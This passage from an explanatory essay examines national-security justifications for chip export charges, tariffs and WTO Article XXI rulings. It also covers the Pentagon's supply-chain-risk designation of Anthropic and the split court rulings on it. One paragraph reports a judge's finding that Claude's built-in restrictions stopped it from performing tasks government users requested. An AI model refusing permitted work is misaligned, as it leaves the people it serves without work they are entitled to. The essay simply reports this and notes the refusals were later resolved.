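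The charge doesn't make anyone safer. A higher price might discourage some Chinese buyers, but the rule already caps how many chips they can get. The best defence of the charge is that the licence conditions protect security, and that the public should get a share if Nvidia profits from a sale the government could have blocked. This is a reasonable argument about who should benefit.

The legal position is uncertain for similar reasons. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) identifies three possible problems:

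- Section 232, the 1962 law behind the tariff, lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten security. Here the government seems to be bringing in chips in order to tax them.
- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bans fees "in connection with" an export licence application. No court seems to have interpreted the ban.
- The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Supreme Court has applied this even to taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exported goods.

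Supporters can answer that the tariff might still apply to some chips meant for American use, and that manufacturers could avoid it by making the China-bound chips in the United States. A court may never settle the matter, because the companies that pay the charge campaigned for the licences and would put them at risk by suing.

### The security exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947 and now part of the World Trade Organization's rules, limits tariffs and bans most export restrictions. Article XXI makes an exception for security. A state may take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action falls into one of three categories:

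- It relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
- The state takes it in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

If the words "which it considers" apply to the whole provision, a state can excuse any measure by invoking security. The drafters worried about this. An American delegate warned in 1947 that governments would use too wide an exception to excuse trade barriers that had "a commercial purpose".

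No WTO panel ruled on the exception until 2019. Russia had stopped Ukrainian trucks and trains bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing its border directly, and banned some of the goods altogether. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that the panel had no power to examine a security measure. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint the main parts of the ruling. The panel reasoned in this order:

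1. Whether an emergency exists is a fact that a panel can judge. It means something like armed conflict, latent conflict, or heightened tension or crisis. Political or economic disagreements aren't enough.
2. The state defines its own essential security interests, but in good faith, so it can't just relabel a trade interest. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely the state has to explain itself.
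3. The measure must be at least plausible as protection for those interests.
4. If it is, the state alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

The panel refused to treat the security exception as "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny", but it still ruled for Russia. The United Nations had recognised an armed conflict, and the panel thought it plausible that limits on transit near Russia's border with Ukraine were security measures.

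The WTO panel's approach is a weak filter because it checks roughly whether a measure targets the stated threat, but not whether a cheaper one would work. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) found obvious economic motives behind Russia's transit bans and questioned whether the bans met the panel's standard of good faith.

Even so, the American steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018, which also rested on Section 232, failed this test. In December 2022, panels hearing complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey ruled that the United States had not shown an emergency in international relations. Washington had pointed mainly to a worldwide glut of metal, and many of the tariffs had fallen on allies.

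The United States rejected the rulings. It says Article XXI is "self-judging", meaning that each state decides what its security requires. In the Russia case it accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but argued that there were no legal criteria for judging a state's view of its own security. It appealed the steel and aluminium rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019 because Washington blocks new appointments. Those rulings have no legal force while the appeals are undecided. WTO members recently failed for the 95th time to start choosing new judges, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*.

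### China's case against the chip controls

China challenged the October 2022 controls at the WTO that December. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists China's claims, including that the controls breach the GATT's ban on export restrictions and its rule that members must treat one another equally. The United States took part in talks, but USTR repeated that national security issues are not for the WTO to review. As of January 2026 the case was officially pending, with no recorded step since February 2023.

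China could have asked for a panel after the talks failed. It may see little point in winning a ruling that Washington can appeal to a court with no judges. A narrow reading of the exception would also expose China's own controls on gallium and rare earths to challenge. In its comments on the Russia case, China accepted that the panel could review the measure but urged it to use "extreme caution".

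The chip controls would probably do better than the steel tariffs under the 2019 panel's reasoning. The United States could argue that exports of advanced chips indirectly supply China's armed forces, or that tension over Taiwan is an emergency. China would answer that most of the buyers are civilian and that rivalry isn't an emergency, but the plausibility standard would favour the United States.

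### How far American courts look

American judges usually ask whether a law allows a measure, and seldom whether the security threat is real. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency law doesn't authorise tariffs, and noted that Section 232 does authorise duties. In 1976 the Court had let a president charge import licence fees under that section. Judges have traditionally given presidents some leeway under Section 232. The Congressional Research Service notes that this leeway might shrink because of a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

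Courts review export controls even less. Congress exempted most BIS decisions from the law that lets companies challenge federal agency decisions as arbitrary. An exporter that thinks a TPP threshold is badly chosen can complain to BIS or Congress but has few grounds to sue beyond a constitutional claim.

### The Anthropic designation

The Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic tested how closely judges will examine a security finding about an American company. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon began using its Claude models in March 2025 and later insisted that they be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which kept defence contractors from using Claude in their work for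 the department.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law used | A military procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements on AI policy | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
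| Designation | Struck down | In force |

The 2018 Act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic argued that this requires bad intent. The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed, reading "otherwise manipulate" to cover ordinary control over how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested, and that a dispute had arisen over its use in a military operation abroad.

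Some of this evidence is weak. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the Pentagon's version after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Under the Act, the secretary must also consider alternatives and find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the judges the Pentagon could simply not buy the product. The best reply is that cancelling one contract wouldn't remove Claude from systems that contractors build for the department. But that would justify a ban on Claude in those systems more easily than a label normally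 kept for companies from hostile countries.

Asking whether the government would have dropped the measure in return for a concession is less useful here than with the H200. The Pentagon presumably would not have designated Anthropic if the company had accepted its terms. Anthropic can call that coercion, while the Pentagon can say that acceptance would have removed the risk.

The ruling also raises concerns for other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that it may turn a law associated with hostile suppliers into one that agencies can use against American companies whose restrictions get in their way. Anthropic told the court that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling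 for adding to contractors' uncertainty.

Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, by the same judges or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December, so the designation still applied.

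### Should judges defer?

The case for deference rests on secrecy, speed and expertise, and each has a good reply.

Officials may be unable to prove a threat without exposing a source. Russia described its emergency to a WTO panel as a "hypothetical question" to avoid disclosing information. But American judges can read classified evidence in private, so secrecy is a better argument against review by the WTO than against review by American courts.

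Officials may also have to act before a hearing, since buyers would stockpile while a court deliberated. Judges can still review the measure afterwards. The 2018 Act lets an agency postpone notice in an emergency if it gives notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable. That condition offers little protection if courts excuse agencies that fail to meet it. Anthropic (2026) says it received the secretary's formal determination 16 days after the date on the document, and according to its rehearing petition, the majority treated the procedural failings as harmless.

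Expertise is the strongest of the three arguments. A judge can't say whether a chip with a TPP of 4,800 is dangerous, or how likely a blockade of Taiwan is, but checking whether a measure matches its stated reason takes much less expertise. Anyone who reads the chip proclamation can see that it defines the threat as a shortage of American-made chips but exempts most of the imports that make up the shortfall.

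Critics of judicial deference say that any industry can claim the security label. Presidents have used Section 232 for steel, cars, copper, lumber and buses, all of which an army uses in some quantity. The best reply is that some mistakes are harder to undo than others. If a judge wrongly blocks an export control, nobody can recall the advanced chips that reach a rival as a result. Congress can repeal a wasteful tariff, although a president who likes the tariff can veto the repeal. This difference supports deference on export controls much more than on tariffs.

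Judges could accept the government's estimate of a threat while insisting that the measure address it. Officials would respond by writing better justifications, and some weak measures would survive review. The October 2022 export controls would probably survive, since BIS explained at length how the chips could help China's military. The government would find it much harder to explain how a payment to the US Treasury makes an H200 chip in China less dangerous.
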